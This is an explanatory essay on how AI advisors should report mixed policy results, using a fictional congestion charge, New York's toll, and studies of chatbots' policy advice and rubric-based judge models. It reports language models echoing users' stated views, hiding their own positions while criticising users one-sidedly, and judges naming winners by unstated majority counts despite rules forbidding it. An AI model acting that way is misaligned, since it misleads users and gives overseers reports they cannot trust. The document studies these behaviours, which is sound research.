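# How AI advisors should report mixed policy results

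## Mixed results and three ways to report them

Policy evaluators choose indicators, such as road injuries per year or local shops' revenue, and estimate how much a policy changed each one. Often the result is mixed, meaning that at least one indicator improves and at least one gets worse. It is then hard to say whether the policy worked, because that depends on how much each change matters as well as how large it is.

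People can now ask an AI advisor that question, meaning a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) used for policy advice. The advisor can combine the indicators into one overall verdict, report them separately, or decline to judge the policy as a whole. Statisticians and government economists faced the same choice long before chatbots existed, and they did much of the useful thinking about it.

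### A charge with four effects

A fictional city starts charging drivers to enter its centre. A year later, its analysts score four indicators from −1 (the worst change anyone could plausibly expect) to +1 (the best). Air quality scores +0.6 and road injuries +0.4, meaning fewer injuries. Small-shop takings score −0.5, and the cost to low-income drivers scores −0.7.

To combine the four scores into one, the analysts need weights. A weight is the share of importance given to a change in one indicator, and the weights add up to 1. The usual formula multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) sets out this formula for British officials. MCDA is a family of methods for comparing options on several criteria, using stated weights or rules.

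| Indicator | Score | Contribution with equal weights (0.25 each) | Contribution with weights of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air quality | +0.6 | +0.150 | +0.210 |
| Road injuries | +0.4 | +0.100 | +0.140 |
| Small-shop takings | −0.5 | −0.125 | −0.075 |
| Cost to low-income drivers | −0.7 | −0.175 | −0.105 |
| Weighted sum | | −0.05 | +0.17 |

Both columns of contributions use the same results for the city, but with different weights. Someone who weights all four indicators equally should call the charge a slight failure, while someone who cares more about air and injuries should call it a success.

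Suppose air quality and injuries together carry a share *p* of the weight, the two losses carry the rest, and each pair splits its share equally. The two gains average 0.5 and the two losses average 0.6, so the weighted sum is 0.5*p* − 0.6(1 − *p*), which is positive once *p* exceeds about 55%. That figure is the switching weight, where the weighted sum changes sign. It is a special case of a switching value, which *The Green Book 2026*, the UK Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, defines as the value a key variable would have to reach for an option to stop being worth the money.

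The 55% depends on the equal splits. If all of the first pair's share goes to air quality and all of the second pair's to shop takings, the verdict switches at about 45%. If the shares go to injuries and low-income drivers instead, it switches at about 64%. So however people split the shares within each pair, the verdict is favourable if they give air quality and injuries more than 64% in total and unfavourable if they give them less than 45%.

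Giving every indicator equal weight is a judgment about how much each one matters, even though it looks neutral. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) makes this point about national league tables. If the city's analysts split air quality into fine particles and nitrogen dioxide, each scoring +0.6, and weighted all five indicators equally, the sum would move from −0.05 to +0.08.

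The overall score also depends on the scale used for each indicator. Suppose shop takings fell by 5%, and the analysts scored this as −0.5 because they thought 10% was the largest plausible fall. Had they thought it was 20%, the score would be −0.25, and equal weights on the original four indicators would give an overall score of about +0.01. A weight therefore applies only to a particular range of change, so analysts shouldn't set it by asking how important shops are in general. The British guide *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) gives the example of a family choosing a car. Safety matters a great deal to them, but if every car on the list is about equally safe, it should get a low weight.

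The same guide includes a worked example with four options and four criteria. With weights of 25%, 50%, 10% and 15%, Option A beats Option C by 85 points to 78.5. If the weights change to 20%, 60%, 10% and 10%, C leads by 83 to 82.5. The other two options score far lower under both sets of weights, so an analyst could reject them with some confidence while leaving the choice between A and C open.

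Choosing between two options doesn't require weights when one dominates the other, meaning it is at least as good on every indicator and better on at least one. A second version of the charge, with a discount for low-income drivers, might score −0.3 on cost to them and match the original on everything else. It would then dominate the original. But neither version dominates having no charge, which scores zero on every indicator, so deciding whether to charge drivers at all still requires weights.

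A weighted sum also assumes that enough clean air can make up for any loss to poorer drivers, which some people will reject. Under the Government Analysis Function's guide, analysts can set a minimum score on a criterion and remove options that fall below it before any weighing. A city that set a minimum of −0.6 on cost to low-income drivers would reject the original charge whatever the weights.

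### Verdict, separate report, or no verdict

The argument for an overall verdict is that the city council must vote to keep the charge or scrap it, and councillors will combine the four scores in their heads if nobody does it on paper. The OECD handbook describes a long dispute between "aggregators", who think a bottom line captures something real and gets the attention of the press and policymakers, and "non-aggregators", who would stop at a good set of indicators because they find the weighting arbitrary. The handbook doesn't settle the dispute. It accepts a single index if the whole process is transparent, but warns that an opaque one can hide a serious failing. For example, the city's overall score of +0.17 includes a score of −0.7 on one of the four measures.

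An advisor that reports "the charge worked" because of that +0.17, without giving the weights, makes the error of undeclared weighting. It gives a verdict on a mixed result without stating the trade-off the verdict assumes, so the reader cannot tell whether to disagree.

A separate report gives the direction, size and certainty of each change and leaves the reader to combine them. Certainty here means confidence that the change is real and that the policy caused it. The best argument for this approach is the division of labour that the Government Analysis Function recommends, in which subject experts judge how each option performs without applying their own preferences, and a separate group of "decision stakeholders" supplies the preferences. An AI advisor is in the expert's position. It may know the research on tolls and injuries very well, but that research does not show how much residents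 of this city would pay for fewer injuries.

Readers can easily take in four indicators but not forty. *Winners and losers* (Brick et al., 2018) describes this as a tension between covering the issue and being understood. Reporting indicators separately also involves value judgements, because someone chose the indicators. For example, giving air quality two lines and shops one makes the charge look better.

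Venugopal (2026) gives the most explicit argument for withholding a verdict in *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models*. He calls a question underdetermined when the facts supplied are compatible with more than one answer, and conjectures that a reply to such a question cannot always do three things at once: follow strictly from the facts, favour no answer without a reason in those facts, and give a concrete answer. In his example, a scholarship could go to student A, who has a grade average of 9.5 and moderate financial need, or student B, who has 8.7 and severe need. A high weight on grades selects A and a low one selects B, but the question does not state the weight. A model that names a student has therefore added its own weight. It can avoid this by asking for the criterion, but then it has not chosen a student.

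The conjecture is nearly true by definition. If a correct answer must follow from the facts, then every verdict on an underdetermined question is incorrect. The conjecture does show that a verdict needs a premise from outside the facts, but not how often an advisor should refuse to give one. Venugopal's practical advice is much softer. He would have the model ask for a criterion if there is none, answer conditionally if several are plausible, and make a recommendation on stated assumptions if the user needs a decision. He also warns against calling two options equally good, since that is itself a claim. An advisor that described the city's −0.05 as the charge having "roughly broke even" would be giving a verdict based on equal weights.

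The conditional answer, or conditional verdict, states the weights or priorities it depends on. For the city, an advisor might report that the charge succeeded if cleaner air and fewer injuries together deserve more than about 55% of the weight, and failed otherwise. This can go at the end of a separate report, and it gives a councillor something to vote on.

An advisor can withhold a verdict without withholding information. In Venugopal's sample refusal, the advisor tells the user only that the selection criterion is missing. It could instead decline to judge the charge but still give all four scores, the certainty of each, and the switching weight. Not knowing the right weights is a reason not to say that the charge succeeded, but it doesn't justify leaving out road injuries.

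### Four situations that look alike

In January 2025, New York City began charging most vehicles $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at peak hours. Findings on whether the charge worked contradict each other in four ways, only some of which are about values.

**A policy can improve some outcomes and worsen others.** In *ICYMI*, a press release, the MTA (2026), the transit agency behind the toll, reported 11% less traffic and 8% fewer traffic injuries in the toll's first year. In *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities*, Joseph, Gibbs and colleagues (2026) used mobile phone data to estimate where people went. They found no significant change in total visits to Manhattan, but visits to shopping destinations fell by 8.5% and grocery visits by 7.9%. These figures can all be right, because they measure different outcomes. But the MTA's headlines listed only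 improvements, which makes the toll look better than no toll in some ways and worse in none.

A common way to weight results is by their monetary value. *Congestion Pricing Was Never About Air Quality* (Komanoff 2026) is by a traffic modeller and long-standing supporter of the toll. He had valued the toll's expected air-quality benefits at $50–60 million a year, against $1.4 billion for drivers' time savings and $750 million for transit users' time. On those weights air quality hardly affects the verdict, and Komanoff found the news that the air had barely changed "confirming". A resident who had backed the toll for cleaner air would see the same news as a failure. Komanoff's figures are forecasts, so they reflect his expectations and weights and don't measure what the toll delivered.

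**Two measures of one outcome disagree.** *Estimated number of seriously injured road users admitted to hospital in France* puts admissions after road accidents at about 100,000 a year between 2010 and 2017. Police figures for the same years range from 26,000 to 30,000. A policy's measured effect could easily differ between the two series, for instance if the policy mostly prevented accidents that are never reported to the police.

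**Studies of the same outcome disagree.** In August 2026, Newsday reported conflicting findings on air quality under New York's congestion pricing. Cornell researchers had found a 22% fall in daily maximum particle pollution, a paper with a Columbia co-author had found a rise in a different particle measure in the South Bronx, and the city's own researchers had found almost no statistically significant change. Some of the disagreement comes from method. The preprint *Variable Short-Term Air Quality Impacts of New York City's Congestion Pricing Policy* found significant falls in fine particles when it compared the toll's first six months with the same months of 2024. After adjusting for trends over time, it found a significant fall at only one site, by the Queensboro Bridge.

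Joseph and colleagues analysed the same data in two ways and show how much method alone can change a result. When they compared Manhattan with areas 5 to 15 km away, visits appeared to fall by 6.5%, and spending fell too. When they chose comparison areas that exchange few travellers with the toll zone, neither total changed significantly. They argue that the first comparison counted some trips twice, because half of the people who commute into the zone travel more than 13 km, so the nearby areas were picking up trips that Manhattan lost. In simulated data, where the researchers knew the true effect, the travel-based method recovered it, while the distance-based method gave zero or the wrong sign at short range. This is decent evidence for preferring the second result, though it comes from the people who designed the method.

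**Different groups gain and lose.** There was no net change in visits, but in the travel-based analysis, visits from the lowest-income quarter of neighbourhoods fell by 4.3%, while visits from higher-income neighbourhoods did not change. Even with only one indicator, adding up results across people requires weights. *The Green Book 2026* weights money by dividing the national median income by the group's median income and raising the result to the power 1.3, so a pound lost by a group on half the national median counts as about £2.46. The Treasury requires officials to show the weighted and unweighted figures together so that decision makers can see the effect of the weighting.

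More data can settle a dispute over whether to use police or hospital counts, or over which comparison area to use, because each dispute concerns a quantity with a true value. Researchers can match police records with hospital records to see which accidents are missing from either set, and they can test ways of choosing a comparison area on simulated cities. Sometimes they will find that the studies measured different things, such as a daily maximum and an average, and then someone has to decide which one matters.

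Better data does not remove a trade-off. Even if the fictional city had perfect data and the four scores were exactly +0.6, +0.4, −0.5 and −0.7, the sum would still be −0.05 with one set of weights and +0.17 with the other. Better data also cannot settle a trade-off between one group's gains and another's losses. Surveys can find out what weights residents hold, but residents will differ, and somebody must still decide whose weights count. An advisor that answers "more research is needed" to a pure trade-off is postponing a question that research cannot answer. The opposite mistake is to answer "it depends on your values" when two studies disagree about a fact, such as how much soot is in the air.

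### When a change may be noise

Any of these four situations can include a change too small to tell apart from chance. The NYC Health Department's *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling* (2026) compared measured pollution with the level projected without the toll, and found no significant difference inside the toll zone. In its guide to the charts, the department says that a margin of error that includes zero means there was no change. This is too strong, because such a margin is also compatible with a small improvement or a small deterioration. A real effect would be hard to detect because, as the department points out, traffic produces only about 14% of the city's fine-particle emissions. By simple proportion, a 10% cut in traffic would remove about 1.4% of them.

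The department then said that the toll was beneficial overall, citing reduced congestion and investment in transit. Its study was about air quality and used traffic counts from some highways only to help explain the pollution readings. The department gave no weights for combining the air results with the other benefits.

Noise can also change the verdict. Suppose the fictional city has few serious crashes in a year, so its injury score of +0.4 could really be anywhere from −0.1 to +0.9. With the weights that favour air and injuries, the sum falls from +0.17 to −0.005 at the bottom of that range. Equal weights give a negative sum at +0.4, but +0.075 at the top of the range. An advisor that drops the injury figure as "not significant" is in effect scoring it as zero, which cuts the sum of +0.17 to +0.03.

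## Advice from six language models on public policy

When asked about a contested policy, a chatbot may agree, disagree or give no verdict, depending partly on which company trained it. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Advising or Convincing?* by putting 220 contested questions to six models. Fifty of the questions concerned public policy, such as whether governments should cancel student debt or replace means-tested welfare with a universal basic income. The rest covered moral dilemmas, etiquette, software engineering and how far people should trust AI.

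Outsiders can use but not download three of the models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, xAI's Grok 4.6 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The other three, Ministral 14B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen3.8-27B, are open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect.

### Four ways of asking one question

For each question, the researchers wrote two opposing one-sentence positions. They asked each model the question in four ways, which they call framings, and started a new conversation each time so that one answer couldn't affect the next.

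- In the forced choice, the model sees both positions and has to come down on one side. The researchers asked six times and took the result as the model's own position.
- In advocacy, the user asks for the strongest good-faith argument for one of the positions.
- In the hypothetical, the user says that someone has asked them the question and that they lean towards one position, then adds "Help me think this through."
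- In advice, the user again states a lean and asks for help, but now has to make the decision personally.

A model's "own position" here means only the side it picks when it has to choose. The researchers don't claim that the model believes in that side.

Two other language models scored each reply from −4 to +4, according to which position it supported and how strongly, with 0 for a balanced reply. Their scores fell within one point of each other 97.7% of the time, but nobody checked them against human ratings. The researchers flipped the signs where necessary so that a positive score always meant support for the replying model's own position.

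Suppose a model picks "don't cancel" in the forced choice on student debt. Its reply to a user who also leans against cancelling scores +3, and its reply to a user who leans towards cancelling scores −1. The average, +1, is the model's *own influence*, or how far its replies favour its own position whoever is asking. Half the difference, (3 − (−1)) / 2 = 2, is its *ask influence*, or how far its replies shift towards the user's view.

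A model that agreed completely with every user would score +4 and −4, giving an own influence of 0 and an ask influence of 4. A model that backed its own side whatever the user thought would score +4 both times, giving an own influence of 4 and an ask influence of 0. In the pair of student-debt replies printed in the paper, Grok likewise scored +4 both times, telling both users that governments should not cancel the debt.

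### Three that follow, one that pushes, two that abstain

When the researchers asked for an argument, all six models could set their own positions aside and argue either side at close to full strength. Across all topics, the influence of the requested side on these arguments averaged 3.87 out of a possible 4, and the influence of the model's own position was near zero.

The models behaved very differently in the hypothetical framing. The table gives the results for the policy questions. A model's average score is the sum of its two influence figures when the user shares its position, and its own influence minus its ask influence when the user doesn't.

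| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Average score, user agrees with model | Average score, user disagrees | Replies with no verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | +3.34 | −2.74 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | +3.09 | −2.59 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | +2.94 | −2.56 | 5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | +2.93 | +0.11 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | +0.98 | −0.36 | 89% |
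| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | +0.68 | −0.60 | 88% |

When users said which way they leaned on a basic income, Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly argued for that side. This is a problem in a policy advisor, because a councillor who already thinks a policy worked would become more confident without learning about anything that went wrong. However, "help me think this through" is ambiguous after a user has stated a view, and some users may want help developing that view.

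Pradhan and colleagues describe Grok as overriding the user. That fits student debt and drug pricing, where all its replies opened with "No" whichever way the user leaned. But across all 50 policy questions, Grok's replies shifted toward the user's side almost as much as toward its own. When the user disagreed with it, its average score was close to neutral. Since Grok nearly always reached a verdict, it probably overrode users on some questions and agreed with them on others. It is still the only one of the six models whose own position had a large influence on its policy replies.

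Sonnet and Muse usually withheld a verdict but still gave information. On student debt and drug pricing, Sonnet offered to "pressure-test" the user's view, then gave the strongest case for whichever side the user held. Because the prompt hadn't asked for a verdict, the figure of about 88% shows that these two models rarely volunteer one, not that they would refuse a direct request. This is a looser kind of abstention than returning "conflicting evidence" as a formal answer, which some fact-checking models can do.

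The two abstaining models look almost the same in the table but differ in the forced choice, where Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on 4%. Sonnet thus had little to withhold, while Muse stated a view of its own in none of its 282 scored policy replies, which Pradhan and colleagues call concealment. However, a hidden position matters much more when it tilts the reply, and Muse's positions hardly affected its advice. Its own influence on policy was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

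In the advice framing, where the user had to act, the models went along with the user less but didn't push their own positions any harder. Ask influence fell by about half a point on average across all the topics, while own influence stayed about the same.

### Criticism without a stated view

To find replies that quietly steer users, the researchers had two language models check every reply for one-sided criticism of a position and for views presented as the replying model's own.

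In the hypothetical framing, models one-sidedly criticised the user's position in 46% of replies when it conflicted with their own, and in 16% when it matched. Of the replies that criticised the user's position, 85% did not disclose that the model had a view. Sonnet disclosed a view in 42% of its critical replies, GPT in 9%, Grok in 1% and Muse in none.

These disclosure figures cover all five topics. The models pushed their own side more than four times as hard on moral questions as on policy, so the 85% may not hold for policy alone. The 85% also combines replies that hid the model's disagreement with replies that made it obvious. For example, Grok wrote that governments should not cancel student debt, and the reply counted as undisclosed because Grok didn't present this as its own opinion. Any reader could see that Grok disagreed with them, though they might have mistaken its opinion for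 an established fact.

The slant in other replies is harder to detect. One question was whether a small software team should regularly use pair programming, where two people write code together. Sonnet's own position was against it. Sonnet pointed out to a user who favoured the practice that the research was more mixed than enthusiasts admit, but it first helped a user who opposed the practice to strengthen their case. Both replies sounded even-handed, yet the judges scored both as favouring Sonnet's side by at least 2 points. An advisor could slant its report of a mixed policy result in the same way, by questioning the injury figures only when it talks to the policy's supporters.

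A model may have a position even when its reply is balanced or agreeable. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a model's internal activity whether the user's lean matched the model's own side. On policy questions, the probe was right 88% of the time for Ministral, against a baseline of 53%, even though Ministral's replies almost always followed the user's lean.

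The researchers then altered that internal activity to push each open-weight model away from its own side. This reversed the replies of two of the three models in the hypothetical framing, where Qwen's average went from +1.29 to −1.76, but left advocacy almost unchanged. These results are good evidence that the position affects advice in some framings and not in others, and the researchers infer that training determines how much it does so. They could not run the test on GPT, Grok or Sonnet, and they acknowledge that the probe may partly measure something broader, such as the model's general persona as an assistant.

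These findings don't show how a model would handle a mixed result. The prompts were requests for opinions and included no table of outcomes, so the models never had to weigh fewer injuries against lower shop takings or decide how much to trust either figure. The study therefore measures how the models tend to give verdicts. Testing whether they weight outcomes without saying so would require a different experiment. Every hypothetical and advice prompt also stated which way the user leaned. The models might respond differently to a neutral question such as "did the charge work?", especially the three that mostly followed the user.

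### What a one-sided summary does to readers

A slanted reply does more harm if it changes readers' opinions. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested for this effect in an experiment with 2,004 people. They registered their main hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

Participants looked at mock search results on one of four publicly debated health issues. Some saw an AI summary that emphasised benefits, others saw one that emphasised harms, and a control group saw no summary. The summary appeared either at the top of the page or in the middle. The researchers then measured attitudes to the issue, intended behaviour and support for related policies.

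The table gives differences from the control group in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers varied. A positive number means a more favourable answer.

| Outcome | Summary emphasising benefits | Summary emphasising harms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attitude to the issue | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intended behaviour | +0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Support for related policies | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

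A shift of −0.23 is small but real. It would move someone from the middle of the control group to about its 41st percentile in support for the policy.

Xu and colleagues count their hypothesis about policy support as confirmed because a joint test of the harm and benefit summaries was significant, but only the harm summaries clearly changed support. The difference in strength between the two effects was not significant (p = 0.097), so the study doesn't show that harms persuade people more than benefits do.

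Placing the summary at the top of the page strengthened its effect on attitudes to the issue but had no detectable effect on policy support. The harm summaries lowered policy support more among people who trusted AI more. Participants rated the harm summaries as more useful than the benefit summaries, so an advisor that learned from user ratings might gradually shift towards reporting harms.

A summary of the fictional city's charge could describe only the cleaner air and fewer injuries, or only the losses to shops and low-income drivers, and every sentence could still be true. The experiment suggests that describing only the losses could reduce support for the charge to some extent. It can't show how much a balanced summary would help, because no group saw one.

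The effect may also be weaker in ordinary conversation. Pradhan and colleagues cite research in which chatbots' advice changed people's judgements even when they knew it came from a bot. But they also cite a study of ordinary political conversations, without deliberate steering, in which the effect could be too small to detect.

### What the developers ask of their models

People seem to rarely ask directly for a political verdict. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations on the company's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and in about 0.01% people asked whom or what to vote for. They more often asked questions that could help them make up their own minds, such as where candidates stood on an issue. If that is typical, a model will influence most people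 through the facts it selects, and rules about opinions will cover only part of the problem.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out the company's rules for its models, separates fixed rules from defaults that developers and users can change. It uses political neutrality as an example of why defaults are written down, because models would behave less predictably if they had to work them out from general principles each time. OpenAI wrote in early 2025 that models should still give thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions, without promoting an agenda. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes the Spec's statement that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda".

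OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026. Objectivity remains a strong default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but a model shouldn't infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear.

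*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about judgement that allows a model to raise consequences the user has overlooked, but not to treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. A charge that reduces injuries but hurts shops is one such case.

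Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude gives balanced perspectives on controversial topics by default. Operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can turn this off, for instance to produce one-sided material for debate practice. The constitution also says Claude should avoid contributing to the loss of "human epistemic autonomy", roughly people's ability to reason and reach conclusions for themselves. According to a passage quoted in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, Claude should lean towards balanced information on political questions and generally not volunteer opinions.

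GPT's results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rules. Its average score on policy shifted from +2.94 to −2.56 depending on the user's lean, even though users hadn't asked it to argue for their side. These results don't test the October 2026 wording, because OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) date the start of the rollout of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model in the same series, to July. But political neutrality was already a default in 2025. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

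Sonnet's policy replies fit Anthropic's rules much better, giving few verdicts and showing little bias towards its own side. The rules may not be the reason, since Muse comes from another company and behaved almost identically. Anthropic also warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution.

### Whether an advisor should state its view

Pradhan and colleagues argue that models should disclose their position when it is shaping their advice. Readers who know which way a reply leans can look for the arguments it left out, and researchers can measure the lean more easily. Sonnet already disclosed a view in many of its critical replies, so disclosure is possible. An advisor with its own view may also be more useful than one that echoes the user. A supporter of the city's charge would learn more from a model that disagreed and brought up the low-income drivers than from one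 that improved the supporter's arguments.

Disclosure may not protect readers much, though. Pradhan and colleagues cite a study in which warning labels changed what people thought of a flattering chatbot without reliably reducing its influence. In their own data, replies that disclosed a view pushed harder on average than those that didn't. This may only mean that models disclose their stronger positions more readily, but it suggests that an advisor can disclose its view and still push it hard.

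The main argument for reticence is scale. A single popular model might advise the mayor, the opposition and half the residents of a city, whereas a newspaper columnist who likes congestion charges is only one of many commentators. Pradhan and colleagues worry that even a slight lean in the model's advice could make opinion across the city more uniform.

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes judging a reticent answer by "maximum equal approval". As many people as possible on each side of a debate should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should approve. An answer that 60% of the charge's supporters and 60% of its opponents consider fair is therefore better than one that 90% of supporters and 40% of opponents consider fair. Stray prefers this test to objectivity, OpenAI's chosen default, which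 he considers too incoherent to be useful.

The approval test could help an advisor choose its wording and decide which indicators to include, but it is a poor guide to facts. If many opponents of the charge refused to believe that injuries had fallen, an advisor could make approval more equal by playing down a well-measured improvement.

When results are mixed, withholding a verdict is the better default, since the advisor can still report every indicator. This makes less sense when a user asks outright for a verdict. OpenAI's rules allow a model to take a side on request, and if it refused, the user would have to guess whether the rest of the reply leaned one way. But "in my view, the charge worked" would give an opinion without the weights behind it. A conditional verdict, which states the weights under which the charge worked, would be more useful because a shopkeeper could disagree with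 the weights without disputing the injury figures.

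## A test of whether models state the trade-offs they assume

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, came much closer than Pradhan and colleagues to testing how models handle a mixed result. They studied language models used as judges. A developer comparing two chatbots often gives a third model both their answers to a question and a rubric (a list of criteria), and asks which answer is better. If each answer wins on some criteria, the judge has a mixed result and, like a policy advisor, it can weight the criteria without declaring the weights.

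Pan and colleagues call this error "silent value completion". They use the term for a verdict that lacks a stated premise, and don't claim to know how the model reached it.

### When a rubric supports a verdict

In their example, someone asks how to get to campus. Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions that walking is free. Answer B recommends one option in a few words. The rubric has four pass-or-fail criteria but no weights.

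| Criterion | A | B | Difference | First weights | Reversed weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives two ways to travel | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Covers the cost | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Recommends a single way | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Is no longer than 12 words | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Total score, A against B | | | | 0.70 to 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.70 |

To check whether the rubric supports a winner, Pan and colleagues use an interval test:

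1. Define the admissible weights, meaning every set of weights that the rubric permits. Here these are the two sets in the table and all the sets between them.
2. Multiply each difference by its weight and add up the results. Find the lowest and highest totals that any admissible weights can produce. Here they are −0.40 and +0.40.
3. Name A if the lowest total is above zero, and B if the highest is below zero. Otherwise, name no winner.

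The travel rubric therefore supports neither answer. Equal weights would produce a tie at 0.50 each, but that tie depends on the choice of equal weights. The total changes linearly with the weights, so its highest and lowest values lie at corners of the permitted set of weights. Linear programming, a standard technique, can find them without trying every possible weighting.

The idea comes from *Ordinal regression revisited* (Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński, 2008), which calls a preference "necessary" if it holds under every way of valuing the criteria that fits what the decision maker has said, and "possible" if it holds under at least one. If the decision maker has said nothing, the only necessary preferences are those where one option dominates the other. Greco and colleagues describe the resulting ranking as "usually very poor" because most pairs of options conflict. An advisor that applied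 the test this strictly would leave many questions open.

However, narrowing the range of admissible weights can add verdicts but never reverse one. If A wins under every weighting in a large set, it also wins under every weighting in any part of that set. People can therefore agree on rough limits without settling exact weights. For example, the fictional city's council would have a supported verdict as soon as it agreed that air quality and injuries together deserve at least 65% of the weight.

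Dominance doesn't always hold if a criterion can have a weight of zero, because an answer that is better only on that criterion doesn't have to win. Pan and colleagues deal with this by requiring every weight to be above zero, or by applying the dominance rule directly.

### Six models and 1,345 conflicts

Pan and colleagues built a test called TradeoffBench from simple tasks such as addition and unit conversion. Software can check the answers exactly on five pass-or-fail criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. One task asks whether 66 or 11 is larger and has two answers to compare. Both are correct, use the right format and contain the required word. Answer A is complete but padded with filler, while answer B is brief but leaves out a supporting fact.

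In the main version of the test, the judge sees five labels instead of the answers themselves. Each label records whether A won, B won or they were level. The prompt tells the judge to name a winner only if one answer dominates the other, to reply "equal" if all five labels are level, and to reply "underdetermined" if each answer wins on something. It also forbids the judge from inventing weights or priorities or taking a majority vote. If the judge breaks these rules, the cause can't be that it misread the answers.

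The researchers ran six open-weight models without step-by-step reasoning on 4,200 pairs. All six correctly answered all 2,566 dominance cases and all 289 ties. The other 1,345 pairs were conflicts, where the only correct reply was "underdetermined".

| Model | Unsupported winners | Share of conflicts | Same winner after the order was swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4-9B | 1,091 | 81% | 176 |
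| Qwen3-8B | 345 | 26% | 72 |
| Phi-4-14B | 301 | 22% | 165 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 237 | 18% | 62 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 140 | 10% | 102 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 119 | 9% | 0 |

The last column comes from a second run in which the researchers swapped A and B. Only 577 of the 2,233 unsupported verdicts stayed the same after the swap. On 766 conflicts, GLM named the first answer listed in both runs, although the order has nothing to do with the criteria.

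All 577 surviving verdicts went to the answer that won on more criteria, although the prompt had banned majority voting. On the 518 conflicts where each answer won on the same number of criteria, no verdict survived. Pan and colleagues tried simpler explanations, such as a model following the last criterion on which the answers differed. These fitted some models, but only the majority count fitted all of them.

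With pass-or-fail scores, counting criteria is the same as giving them equal weights. Suppose A wins on four criteria and B on one. Equal weights put A ahead by 0.60, but if B's criterion deserves 60% of the weight and the others 10% each, B leads by 0.20. According to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026), existing rubric-based judges typically weight every criterion equally.

Few users would write a rule as explicit as TradeoffBench's. When the researchers asked only which answer was better overall, and allowed a tie, the six models named a winner in 97% to 100% of cases. These cases were 849 conflicts that remain unresolved even if correctness must count at least as much as completeness, and completeness at least as much as everything else. Naming a winner didn't violate any instruction, and the models had to reply with a single label, so they couldn't explain a weighting.

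### What reasoning can and cannot fix

The researchers tested three models further, with step-by-step reasoning on and then off. They used all 243 possible combinations of the five labels, 180 of which are conflicts, and varied the order, format and random seed to get 9,720 judgments of conflicts. With reasoning off, the models named 2,075 unsupported winners, about 21%. With it on, they named two. In one case the model overlooked a label, and in the other it acknowledged that the criteria split four to one but still named the majority's choice.

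Layout also made a big difference. With reasoning off, the error rate was 37% when the results came as a list of word labels, but under 4% when they came as a table with one row per criterion.

Reasoning models can therefore follow a rule against undeclared weighting, but they behave differently without it. Pan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol the full text of 200 conflicting pairs, each in both orders, and asked it to compare the answers on the five criteria and then give an overall assessment. The model was free to explain its assessment and to reply that the winner was underdetermined.

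The model gave that reply 220 times out of 400, but it named a winner 176 times. Its own comparison had shown a conflict in all 176. It stated a premise for resolving the conflict in 52 of these replies and was ambiguous in five. In the other 119, or 29.8% of the 400, it stated none.

GPT-6.1-sol also tended to decide by counting criteria. It named a winner in 5% of cases where the criteria split one against one, 66% where they split two against one, and 96% where they split four against one. Whenever the split was uneven and it named a winner, it chose the option that more criteria favored.

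When the researchers added the explicit rule, unsupported verdicts on the same texts fell from 176 to zero. That version also limited the model to a one-label reply, so the rule may not account for the whole drop. Smaller reasoning models still made mistakes on full text with the rule. Qwen3-8B made 84 out of 400, and Qwen3.8-27B made 31.

The 29.8% figure probably overstates the problem for ordinary writing. GPT-6.1-sol did much better on answers to real requests, where the criteria were helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. It named a winner in 36 conflicts and stated a premise in 29 of them. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, stated a premise in all 47 of its verdicts. Perhaps it is easier to explain why truth should outweigh helpfulness than why brevity should outweigh a required word.

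But Pan and colleagues set a low bar for a stated premise, passing any reply that favored one option while noting that it was worse on some criterion. "The charge worked, despite the losses to shops" would pass, though a reader couldn't tell from it how large a loss would have changed the verdict.

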